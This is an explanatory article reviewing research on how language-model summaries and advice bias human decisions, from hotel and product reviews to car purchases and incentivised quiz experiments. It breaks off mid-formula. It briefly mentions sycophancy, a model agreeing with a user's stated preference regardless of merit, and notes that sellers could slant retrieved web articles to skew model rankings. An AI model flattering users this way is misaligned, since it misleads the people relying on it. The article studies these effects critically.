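# Cognitive biases introduced by language models and their effect on human decisions, from low stakes to high

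## How a language model's answer can bias a decision

A language model is a program that has learned to write text from a very large body of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people use them to summarize long documents, look up facts and get advice. They often make decisions after reading only the model's text, not the material behind it. Psychologists have studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgement from what the evidence or the person's own aims support, since the 1970s. A newer question is how far a model's text can cause such biases, and how this affects people's decisions.

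AI-written summaries can bias everyday decisions such as booking a hotel. A traveller might read a short summary of several hundred guest reviews that mentions a lively location, when many guests had complained of noise at night. The traveller books a room and sleeps badly. *Soft Deception by Design*, a field study of such summaries, found that they were more positive than the reviews they summarised. The difference was greater for weaker hotels and those with few reviews, where guests most need to know about problems.

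Many experiments on this kind of influence use decisions in which a mistake matters about as much as a bad night in a hotel. The same person may also ask a chatbot about a mortgage or a lump in the neck, and it is unclear whether the experiments show what happens in such consequential decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* quotes the computer scientist Abeer Alessa, whose team found that people were more willing to buy a product after reading a model's summary than after reading the original review. Alessa said that in a high-stakes setting "the impact could be much more extreme".

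The claim that a model's bias matters more when the stakes are higher can mean three things. People might defer to the model more often, each mistake might do more harm, or the total harm might be greater. The total depends on the first two and on how often the situation arises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a misleading answer sways 30 of 100 shoppers, who lose £20 each, and 3 of 100 borrowers, who lose £5,000 each. Far fewer borrowers are swayed, but they lose £15,000 in total, compared with £600 for the shoppers.

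### The steps from source to cost

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, describe the core of the process for summaries: the model alters a text, the altered text sets off a bias in the reader, and the reader chooses differently than the original would have led them to. With the source at one end and the consequences at the other, the whole chain runs as follows:

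source material → alteration by the model → what the reader believes → what the reader chooses → what it costs

A language model's answer can alter information in several ways. A summary of a mixed review can make it sound more positive or negative than it is, overemphasize the opening paragraph, or leave out the complaint in the last one. The model can also state as fact something that isn't in the source. If the user has revealed a preference, the model may agree with it regardless of its merit, which researchers call sycophancy.

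Each step by which a model biases a decision can fail. First, the model may not change the tone of its source. When Alessa and colleagues had four fairly small models summarise news interviews, the models changed the overall tone in 22% to 26% of cases and kept it in the rest. Second, the reader may notice the bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly, but resisted when the bias was extreme. If that pattern is general, extreme bias does less damage per reader than moderate bias.

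A reader can even switch to the right answer after the model gives a wrong one. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), people with medical training answered exam questions and then read a model's analysis of each. In 32 cases, a participant switched from a wrong answer to the correct one after reading an analysis that gave a wrong answer.

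People may also believe an answer without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed with a chatbot or another person how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They rated the chatbot more trustworthy and its advice more convincing, but the experiment found no reliable difference in how much they gave. Finally, a bad choice may do no harm, because the noisy hotel happens to have a quiet room at the back or a colleague catches the mistake in time.

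### Five biases in the reader

Five biases recur in this research. The examples below are illustrations.

| Bias | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Wording or tone changes a choice although the facts are the same | A patient accepts an operation with "90% survival" and refuses one with "10% mortality" |
| Primacy bias | The reader gives too much weight to what comes first | A buyer remembers the praise that opens a summary and forgets the fault at its end |
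| Anchoring | An initial figure or cue pulls later judgement towards it | A chatbot mentions £500,000, and the seller's own valuation of the house creeps up |
| Confirmation bias | The reader favours information that fits an existing belief | Someone sure that a law has passed accepts a chatbot's false "yes" |
| Authority bias | The reader accepts a claim because its source seems expert | Someone with no view on the law accepts the same "yes" because the chatbot sounds informed |

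The last two rows, which follow an example from Alessa and colleagues, show how the same invented answer can sway two readers through different biases. The outcome alone is therefore not enough to identify the bias.

Framing needs the most care because its strict definition requires identical facts, and a summary that makes a review sound more positive usually drops some facts as well as changing the tone. If a reader then buys the product, part of the effect may come from the missing information, which would influence even a perfectly rational reader. An example from Cheng and colleagues has the same problem. They treat "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as two wordings of the same data, but the two sentences report different facts, since a patient can fail to improve without suffering an adverse effect.

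Participants' explanations in the same experiment show some signs of these biases. One participant dropped a correct answer about cervical cancer after fixing on a phrase in the analysis about disrupted cell growth, which the researchers read as anchoring. The most common pattern was deference to the AI as an expert source, which appeared in 58.9% of the explanations the researchers coded. But participants wrote their explanations after seeing the correct answers, and "I trusted the AI" is an easy explanation for a change of mind that turned out badly, so the explanations suggest mechanisms but don't establish them.

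### A biased model and a biased reader

A language model induces a bias when the way it selects, words or invents content makes a person's decisions depart systematically from what the evidence supports. This is separate from showing a bias, where the model's own choices depart in that way. Testing a model for cognitive biases therefore does not measure the danger to its users.

Many studies have measured the biases that models show. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model twice, once with a feature that might trigger a bias and once without, and measured the bias as the difference. In an anchoring question, for example, the model had to consider whether more or less than 80% of people have a disease before estimating the true share. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all well behind the best models of late 2026. When the models compared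 two items, their preference depended on the order of presentation in 30% to 66% of cases. On multiple-choice opinion questions, they picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, against about 37% by chance. Triggers such as anchors and sunk costs had smaller effects, averaging 3 to 8 percentage points. A larger study, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), examined eight biases in 45 models using 2.8 million responses and found that greater model size reduced bias by up to 39.5%.

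Neither measurement involves a reader. A model that favours whichever option comes first won't pass that bias on to someone who only asks it to explain a contract. Even a leaning that bears directly on the decision can disappear in conversation, as Maier and colleagues found. When they asked their model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In live chats, when the same model named a sum at all, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost exactly what human advisers suggested. It had adapted to the people it was talking to. Generosity is hardly a cognitive bias, but for biases too, what a model chooses on its own is a poor guide to what it will tell someone.

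A model can also be right and still mislead its reader. In the medical exam experiment, when the participant and the model both started with the correct answer, the participant switched to a wrong one 5.6% of the time (compared with 10.3% when the model was wrong). Some of those participants would probably have switched without the model, because people who reconsider a hard question sometimes abandon a right answer. Still, a test of the model's accuracy would have counted all these cases as successes.

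To show that a model has passed a bias on to a reader, an experiment has to measure the bias in both. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 123 university students in Bangladesh, who wrote career plans for fictional graduates. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. The researchers scored each plan by the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent, goal-directed or high-achieving, and compared the plans for men with those for women.

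| Who wrote the essays | Gap in favour of men (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model with instructions to stereotype, alone | 34 |
| Students with that model's help | 24 |
| Students without AI | 12 |
| Students with a neutral model's help | 3 |

The students passed on part of the model's slant, but a gap of 12 points existed without any AI, so the bias that the model induced is nearer 12 points than 24. Without a comparison group, readers' own prejudices would be attributed to the model. The groups were small, about 20 essays for each gender in each condition, and the researchers had instructed the model to stereotype, so the result shows that transfer can happen but provides little evidence of how often ordinary assistants cause it. Hossain and colleagues also cite an earlier German-language study that found no transfer, which they think is probably because its assistant had no measurable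 bias.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, what the person does with the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews attempts to distinguish the two and points out that people may have to use a system they distrust. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. A person who follows every suggestion from a mostly accurate system will score well on accuracy despite overrelying each time the system errs.

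*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can follow an assistant they consider unreliable. Participants learned, question by question, that an assistant had been wrong four times out of four, and they later rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. On the fifth question, 61% still sided with it. The researchers had picked a question on which each person felt unsure, and they estimated the chance of switching without any persuasion at about 40%, so the assistant did influence people's answers, but less than the 61% suggests.

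Automation bias is a narrower term than overreliance and means accepting a machine's output in place of checking other available evidence. Someone who checks carefully and is still fooled has overrelied without automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, and commission errors, where a person adopts a wrong output. It reports that wrong AI advice overturned previously correct judgements at a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images.

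For numerical judgements the standard measure of reliance is the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees the adviser's figure and estimates again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km, hears 500 km from an adviser and settles on 450 km. The person has moved 50 of the 100 km towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice changed nothing, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely.

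Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. Researchers often treat 0.5 as the rational benchmark, because averaging two independent, well-meant estimates tends to beat using either one alone. This benchmark suits an adviser of roughly equal skill but is too low for a much better one. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found average weights of 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert, so the weight people gave AI advice was close to the usual range for any advice.

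The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first guess. If the first guess is 400, the advice 402 and the final answer 410, the weight is 5, which is meaningless. The forecasting experiment therefore left out rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first guess. Many researchers also reset negative values to zero, which hides people who moved away from the advice and, as Bailey and colleagues note, raises the average. The measure also doesn't account for how good the advice was.

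When people choose between options, researchers often use the switch fraction instead, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Both measures require a first answer, and the traveller who opens the hotel summary has not formed one. For summaries, researchers therefore usually compare people who read the model's version with people who read the original.

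### What is at stake, and for whom

"High stakes" can refer to personal stakes, which are what the decision-maker gains or loses by being right or wrong, or to gravity, which is how severe the consequences of a wrong decision are for anyone affected. The two can vary separately. An official who rejects an asylum claim makes a grave decision but may lose nothing by getting it wrong. The term "gravity" comes from *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), which varied how serious an error would be and found that people avoided algorithms more often in the graver situations.

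Experiments also differ in whether the decisions have real consequences. When a doctor judges a written case for a study, the topic is serious, but no patient will take the drug. Similarly, participants in the medical exam experiment answered questions about serious illness, but their answers changed nobody's treatment. They were paid about $12 an hour, and their medical training was self-reported. In the donation experiment, the stakes were modest but real, because the researchers would pay out the lottery prize as the winner had decided.

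In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) criticises studies with high-stakes tasks for lacking real or even perceived consequences for participants, and tries to introduce such consequences. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in cartoon creatures with an AI's help. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. Because the bonus, required accuracy and severity of the disease all increased together, any difference between the groups could come from any of them. Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50 at the end, so the threat of losing the bonus was not real.

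## Shopping from AI-written review summaries

The suggestion that a model's bias could have much more extreme effects at high stakes comes from a study of ordinary shopping. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models alter the texts they summarise, then tested whether people choose products differently after reading an altered version. They released a preprint in July 2025, before peer review, and published the final paper in December. The preprint had no human experiment, and its headline rates are lower than the published ones.

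### How often the models changed the tone

The researchers had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. They used six models, all of them small or old by the standards of late 2026: Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source text and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The first measure is the share of summaries whose label differs from the label of the source:

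framing-change fraction = summaries with a different label from their source / all summaries

In symbols, φ = (1/n) Σ 1(fᵢ ≠ gᵢ), where n is the number of summaries, fᵢ is the label of source i, gᵢ is the label of its summary, and 1(...) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The second measure looks for summaries that favour the opening of the source. The researchers cut each source into three equal parts and calculated how close in meaning the summary was to each part, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. They counted a summary as showing primacy bias if it was closer to the first part than to the middle part by more than 0.05:

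primacy score = summaries closer to the opening than to the middle by more than 0.05 / all summaries

In symbols, ψ = (1/n) Σ 1(bᵢ > mᵢ + 0.05), where bᵢ and mᵢ are summary i's similarities to the beginning and the middle.

| Model | Tone changed: reviews | Tone changed: interviews | Opening favoured: reviews | Opening favoured: interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
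| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

The published averages are 26.42% for changes of tone and 10.12% for primacy. The preprint had 21.86% and 5.94%, the averages of the first four rows. The increase comes entirely from Qwen and Gemma, which the team added after a peer reviewer asked why they were missing. Both are newer than the other four models, so in this small group the newer models altered the interviews more often and favoured the opening more often in both kinds of text.

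In the preprint, Alessa and colleagues broke down the changes in tone for the first four models. With Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. Only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. Overall, the four models made a review less favourable in about 12% of cases and more favourable in about 8%. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* described the models as leaning positive, the reverse of what these four did with product reviews.

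Some of the measured changes are probably labelling errors by GPT-4o-mini, the model used as a judge. One peer reviewer likened this use of the model to "asking someone to proofread their own writing". Alessa and colleagues replied that, on 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed with the customers' own star ratings 92% of the time, counting one or two stars as negative, three as neutral and four or five as positive. That is good agreement, but the framing-change fraction needs correct labels for both the review and the summary. If the judge made independent mistakes on 8% of each, it would report a change in up to 15% of cases where the tone had stayed the same. Three of the models had rates of 14.5% to 16% on reviews. The judge's actual rate of false changes may be lower, because its mistakes are probably not independent (a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary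 that is hard to classify) and some customers give stars that don't match their words.

In one example from the preprint, a customer likes a Samsung tablet's apps and looks, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and ends by announcing a return. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the apps, storage, battery and return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counts as a framing change, though many readers would call both negative.

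The reviewers also objected that the study had no human summarisers for comparison. Any summary leaves things out, and a person condensing the same tablet review might shift its tone just as often. Alessa and colleagues accepted that they could not tell whether models were better or worse than people, but argued that nobody could employ people to summarise at this scale, so the practical question is whether the models' error rate is acceptable. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to put summaries on its site, but it leaves open how much of the 26% is due to language models and how much to shortening any text.

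The primacy score has a similar weakness. Alessa and colleagues assumed that every part of an interview matters equally, and a senior reviewer replied that in that case "there would be no point in summarization". An opening that names the product and gives a verdict will resemble any competent summary. The team's further tests showed that summaries resembled the opening more than the middle too consistently for chance, but the difference was small. In the preprint, average similarity was 0.83 to 0.86 for the opening and 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle. The team described the 0.05 threshold as a simple rule of thumb.

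It is also unclear how typical the reviews were. The team described them as a random sample in the preprint but told peer reviewers that it had picked the 1,000 longest, because primacy bias is stronger in long texts. By that account, the shortest review had 790 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 600 words. The tablet review has about 220 words. If the long reviews produced the published rates, the primacy figure is probably too high for the few sentences that most customers write.

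### The 60% error rate on news

The third published rate, 60.33%, comes from questions about politics, not products. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* nevertheless reported that the models hallucinated, or stated something false as if it were fact, 60% of the time when asked about the reviews. The team collected 2,801 descriptions of political news from after April 2025, later than the training data of the models they tested, and produced a negated version of each. Three models, the two Llamas and Phi-3-mini, had to answer "True" or "False" to every item, with no "don't know" option.

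The published figure matches the average of the three models' rates of calling true stories false. Those rates were 25% for Llama-3-8B, 65% for Llama-3.2-3B and 91% for Phi-3-mini. The preprint put the overall rate at 57.33%. Phi-3-mini answered "False" to nearly everything, so it also correctly rejected 98% of the negated stories. A stricter measure in the preprint counts an answer only if the model gets both the true story and its negation right. Random guessing would score 25% on this measure, and the three models scored 21%, 15% and 8% respectively.

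The models did almost as badly on stories from 2016 to 2020, which predate their training cutoffs: they labeled about 55% of the true ones false. The cutoff therefore explains only about 6 points of the 60% error rate, and most of the rest comes from weak models being forced to answer. A chatbot that can search the web or decline to answer has a different task, so the 60% is a poor guide to how often a shopper or a newspaper reader would get a false answer today.

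### The purchase experiment

The best-known result comes from an experiment the researchers ran in response to a peer reviewer, who said the paper's biggest problem was that they had never tested whether altered text affects human decisions. They recruited 70 people, some of whom read original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, while others read summaries by a language model. The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, in which a neutral or negative review had turned positive.

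People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more, which would be £1.35 on a £30 headlamp. Alessa and colleagues described the first result as people being "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. Live Science reported more exact shares of 83.7% and 52.3%, a gap of 31.4 points.

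Participants said what they would do but bought nothing, so they lost nothing if they chose badly. According to ScienceBlog, they chose between two manufacturers of each product, one with a summary that had turned positive and the other with a text that kept its original tone. If that is right, 52% is close to what random picking would produce, and 84% shows a preference for one product over its rival, which is weaker evidence of influence than a decision to buy.

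The texts that the two groups read also differed in both length and tone. One group read a summary with a positive tone, and the other read a full review with a neutral or negative tone. The experiment apparently had no third group reading faithful summaries, which would have shown whether shortening the text affects choices by itself. It does show that people are more willing to buy a product after reading a favourable text about it than after reading an unfavourable one. Few would have doubted this, although the size of the gap surprised the researchers. The gap is also not purely a framing effect, since the favourable summaries had probably dropped some complaints.

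The statistical test for purchase choices overstates how certain the result is. Alessa and colleagues reported a chi-squared statistic of 78. When the test compares two groups on a yes-or-no choice, the statistic can't exceed the number of choices, so the team must have pooled several choices from each of the 70 participants. Assuming groups of equal size, the statistic and the reported percentages imply between 660 and 690 choices, or nine to ten per participant. The plain chi-squared test treats these choices as independent, but someone who is easily persuaded by one summary is probably easily persuaded by the next. For willingness to pay, the team used a mixed-effects model, which can account for repeated answers from the same person.

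Correcting the test would probably not eliminate the effect. In the worst case, each person's choices would be so alike that the experiment had only 70 independent observations. If half of the participants were in each group, a gap of 84% to 52% would then give a test statistic of about 8, which would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000. ScienceBlog also reports that the effect appeared for nearly every type of product, so one or two unusually persuasive summaries are unlikely to explain it.

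### The effect across all summaries

The 32-point gap applies to summaries that turned a neutral or negative review positive. A shopper who reads an ordinary summary usually gets one that kept the tone of its source. The preprint's breakdown of Amazon reviews allows a rough estimate of the average effect. About 4% of summaries moved to positive from neutral or negative, and if each of them raised purchases by the full 32 points, the average over all summaries would be:

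0.04 × 32 points ≈ 1.3 points

In other words, of 1,000 shoppers who each read one summary in place of one review, about 13 more would say yes.

This estimate applies the effect of hand-picked, extreme examples to every summary that turned positive, which probably makes it too high. It also assumes that all other summaries had no effect, including those that made a review less favourable. About 10% of summaries went from positive to neutral, and if each lowered purchases by about 12 points, they would cancel the whole gain. On the other hand, the 4% comes from the four older models. Qwen and Gemma changed the tone of reviews more often than three of those four, but the researchers' reply reporting these rates did not give the direction of the changes.

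An average over all products also understates the effect on products with neutral or negative reviews. Only those reviews can be turned positive, and most reviews on shopping sites are favourable. If one review in five were neutral or negative (an invented figure), the 4% of all summaries that turn a review positive would be 20% of the summaries of neutral or negative reviews, and the average effect for products with such reviews would be about 6 points. These summaries would do most of their harm to people considering the worst products.

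One of the peer reviewers had raised a similar question, asking whether changing the tone in 21% of summaries is a problem and whether 10% would be acceptable. Answering that requires knowing how the effect on readers grows with the amount of change, which Alessa and colleagues agreed was important and unknown. They tested only extreme changes, so we can't tell from their data whether a mild shift, such as from positive to neutral, has a third of the effect or none.

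### Attempts to correct the summaries

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing these errors. Some only change the instructions, such as the self-awareness prompt, which describes the model as an unbiased summariser that must keep the original sentiment. Others change the procedure, such as weighted summaries, which splits the text into three parts, summarises each within about a third of the total length, and joins the results. A third group changes how the model chooses words as it writes. Weighted token decoding makes negative words less likely, and Mirostat decoding adjusts the randomness of word choice after each step to keep the text's unpredictability constant.

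For Llama-3-8B, the preprint's results were as follows.

| Method | Tone changed: reviews | Tone changed: interviews | Opening favoured: reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Self-awareness prompt | 15.2% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| Weighted summaries | 15.1% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Mirostat decoding | 13.8% | 31.3% | 15.5% |
| Weighted token decoding | 13.6% | 24.9% | 18.4% |

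No method in the table lowered the rate of tone changes by more than a point, and all of them at least doubled the primacy score. Weighted summaries were closer in meaning to every part of the source, and average similarity rose from 0.84 to 0.91. But similarity to the opening rose too, so more summaries met the fixed 0.05 threshold for bias. The primacy score can therefore get worse while coverage of the whole text improves.

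The results also depended on the model. The self-awareness prompt reduced tone changes in Phi-3-mini's review summaries from 34.5% to 25.5%, but raised them in Llama-3.2-3B's from 14.9% to 24.0%. Phi-3-mini had the most room to improve because it started with the highest rate. A company using one of these corrections would have to test it on its own model and kind of text, and retest it after changing either.

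Weighted token decoding gave Llama-3-8B its lowest rate of tone changes on reviews, because the most common change was from positive to neutral and removing negative words counteracts that. But removing negative words also makes a summary more likely to turn a complaint into praise, the kind of change that swayed people in the purchase experiment. Because the rate counts all tone changes equally, it can fall even as these more harmful changes become more frequent.

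Epistemic tagging, in which the model has to state high or low confidence along with its answer, was the most successful method for the news questions. On news from after the cutoff, it raised the share of pairs the model got right from 8% to 29% for Phi-3-mini and from 15% to 23% for Llama-3.2-3B, but lowered it from 21% to 19% for Llama-3-8B. The confidence labels were nearly useless for spotting wrong answers. Llama-3-8B marked at least 98% of its answers as high confidence, both before and after the cutoff. Telling the models their cutoff date made all three worse on new stories.

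### Summaries on real shopping sites

Alessa and colleagues had models summarise reviews one at a time, but the summaries on shopping sites usually condense many at once. In March 2026 Joanna Quan and Wenqi Shen of Virginia Tech presented *Soft Deception by Design*, which examined the AI summaries that TripAdvisor showed for 905 hotels in 21 American cities. They scored the tone of each summary and of 96,630 guest reviews from the preceding year with VADER, a tool that uses a list of emotional words to rate text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. This gap of 0.23 was much larger for poorly rated hotels, peaking at 0.45 for those with about 2.5 to 3 stars.

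Part of this gap may come from how the scores are calculated. VADER adds up the ratings of individual words and compresses the total into its scale, so a text with several kind words and one complaint can still score close to +1. Suppose a hotel has 100 reviews, 85 scoring 0.95 and 15 scoring −0.6, for an average of 0.72. A summary that accurately reports clean rooms, friendly staff and occasional noise could still score 0.95. The gap would be 0.23 even though the summary distorted nothing. It would be largest for hotels whose guests disagree, which is roughly where Quan and Shen found the largest gap.

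Quan and Shen also found that the summaries' scores varied less from hotel to hotel than the reviews' scores did, so someone who reads only the summaries has less information for telling a mediocre hotel from a good one. They argue that this favours weak hotels, because travellers can't penalise a fault that the summary obscures. They studied only one platform and did not measure bookings, so their study doesn't show how many travellers chose a worse hotel as a result.

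In a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, Wang, Tong and Dong (*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, 2025) found that adding an AI summary of reviews raised purchase rates. Users also spent less time on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. Purchases may have risen because travellers who could compare more hotels in the same time found a suitable one more often, so the increase alone does not show that the summaries misled anyone. But users who spend less time on the reviews themselves are less likely to notice when a summary is wrong.

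Cars are the most expensive purchases in this research. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran an experiment with 152,634 users of a car-selling platform in Asia, where the average vehicle cost about $62,000. Some users saw no review summary. Others saw a summary that listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths. It was labeled "AI-Generated", labeled "Human Editor-Generated" or left unlabeled. The table shows purchases per 10,000 users, calculated from the counts in each group. Users who saw no summary made 28 purchases per 10,000.

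| Label on the summary | Strengths and weaknesses | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 39 |
| Human editor | 44 | 50 |
| AI | 17 | 40 |

Without a label, purchases rose from 32 to 39 per 10,000 when the summary left out every weakness. That is a difference between 70 and 85 buyers, which could be due to chance. With the AI label, leaving out the weaknesses more than doubled purchases, from 17 to 40. Most of that gap arose because the AI-labelled list of weaknesses put buyers off, so that they bought much less often than people who saw no summary. Choi and colleagues suggest that people assume an AI has processed all the reviews, so a weakness it reports seems widespread, and that this matters a lot to someone about to spend $62,000.

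The car experiment shows that the content of a summary can affect expensive purchases made with real money, and that the effect depends on who the buyer thinks wrote the summary. It can't show whether summaries affect expensive purchases more or less than cheap ones, because every product on the platform was expensive. Its percentages aren't comparable with the 84% and 52% from San Diego, because almost everyone who looks at a car online leaves without buying it, so even doubling sales raises the purchase rate by only a fraction of a percentage point.

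*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, on questions such as which magnesium supplement is best. Models answer these by retrieving comparison articles from the web, many of which use wording meant to influence buyers. All seven models changed their product rankings when the researchers applied 19 techniques from advertising and communication research to the articles. The study measured bias in the models' choices and involved no shoppers. But it suggests that sellers could bias a model's recommendations by slanting the articles it retrieves, a possibility the San Diego experiment did not cover.

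### The remark about high stakes

Alessa made the remark about "much more extreme" effects when UC San Diego announced the results, and acknowledged that the tests "were set in a low-stakes scenario". The experiment did not test whether higher stakes would strengthen the effect. Every participant considered household goods with no money at risk, and the researchers did not compare cheap products with expensive ones.

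The measure they used also leaves limited room for a more extreme result. If 52% of people say yes after reading the original, the gap can't exceed 48 points even if every reader of the summary says yes. The effect could be much larger than 32 points only for a decision that few people would make without the summary. The remark makes more sense as a claim about consequences, which fits the examples Alessa gave Live Science: summaries of healthcare documents and of students' profiles in school admissions. Mistakes in either would be more serious than buying a poor headlamp, so the same 32-point effect could do far more harm even if readers were no easier to sway.

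## Quiz and reasoning questions with money for correct answers

To find out whether people defer to a model more or less when the stakes are higher, researchers have to vary only the stakes. Headlamp buyers and car buyers differ in much more than the money at risk, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes.

The experiments in this section avoid the problem by giving everyone the same questions and randomly choosing who earns money for correct answers. The questions also have known answers, so the researchers can tell when someone has followed bad advice. In the San Diego experiment, nobody could say which participants ought to have bought the headlamp. But these experiments involve only personal stakes, so they can't show how people behave when a mistake would hurt a patient or a defendant.

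### A month's income for a correct answer

Economists have long disagreed about whether cognitive biases matter when real money is involved. In 1986 Richard Thaler described a standard way of dismissing laboratory evidence of bias: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this claim without AI. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for bonuses that were very large by local standards. The ordinary bonus for a correct answer was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), and the high bonus was 13,000 ($130), more than the median participant's monthly earnings of 12,000.

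Participants first answered two questions with no bonus, then two on a different bias for either the ordinary or the high bonus. The researchers paid out on one of the second pair, picked at random. The stakes were real, unlike those in Johnson's experiment with cartoon creatures. The laboratory strictly forbids deceiving participants, and about two-thirds of them remembered the exact size of the bonus when asked afterwards.

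One question was about breast cancer screening. Participants read that 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, that 80% of women with cancer test positive, and that 9.6% of women without it also test positive. They had to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. The answer is therefore:

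8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%

Most people give a much higher figure. They focus on the 80% and forget how rare the disease is, a bias known as base-rate neglect. Only 11% of answers to such questions came within 5 percentage points of the correct one.

Another task came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings in total, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5, but many people answer 10, which would make the bat cost 110 and the total 120. In a third task, participants had to decide which of four cards they needed to turn over to check whether a rule had been broken. The cards showed numbers and colours in the abstract version, and the ages and drinks of people in a bar in the familiar version.

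The table gives the share of correct answers, calculated from the regression estimates in the paper.

| Task | Ordinary bonus | Very high bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, given as percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract version | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, bar version | 59% | 62% |

The last task tested anchoring. Participants used a digit of their phone number to generate an arbitrary number, either about 20 or about 80, and then made estimates such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Those with the higher number gave estimates that were about 30 higher with the ordinary bonus and about 31 higher with the high bonus.

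People tried harder for the high bonus, spending 39% longer on the questions than people with the ordinary bonus, but only the reflection test showed a statistically significant improvement. Enke and colleagues could rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the abstract versions of the base-rate and card tasks, but they could not rule out gains of 14 to 18 points on the more familiar versions. The evidence that money doesn't help is therefore much firmer for the harder, abstract versions.

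The likely reason for the pattern is that anyone who doubts the answer "10" can check it by adding up the prices, while someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result gains little from looking at the question for longer. Across all the tasks, an extra minute was associated with a rise of only about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer. The 68 researchers and students who forecast the results expected bonuses to help more, predicting an average improvement of 25% from no bonus to the ordinary one and another 25% from the ordinary bonus to the high one.

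### Why higher stakes should reduce overreliance

With an AI's answer on the screen, people have another decision to make, which is whether to accept it or work the problem out themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for when accepting is worthwhile. Suppose the AI is right with probability P(AI), and the person would be right with probability P(H) after solving the problem alone. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. Accepting the AI's answer has the expected value

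P(AI) × γ − (1 − P(AI)) × β

and solving the problem has the expected value

P(H) × γ − (1 − P(H)) × β − λ

The person does at least as well by accepting when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

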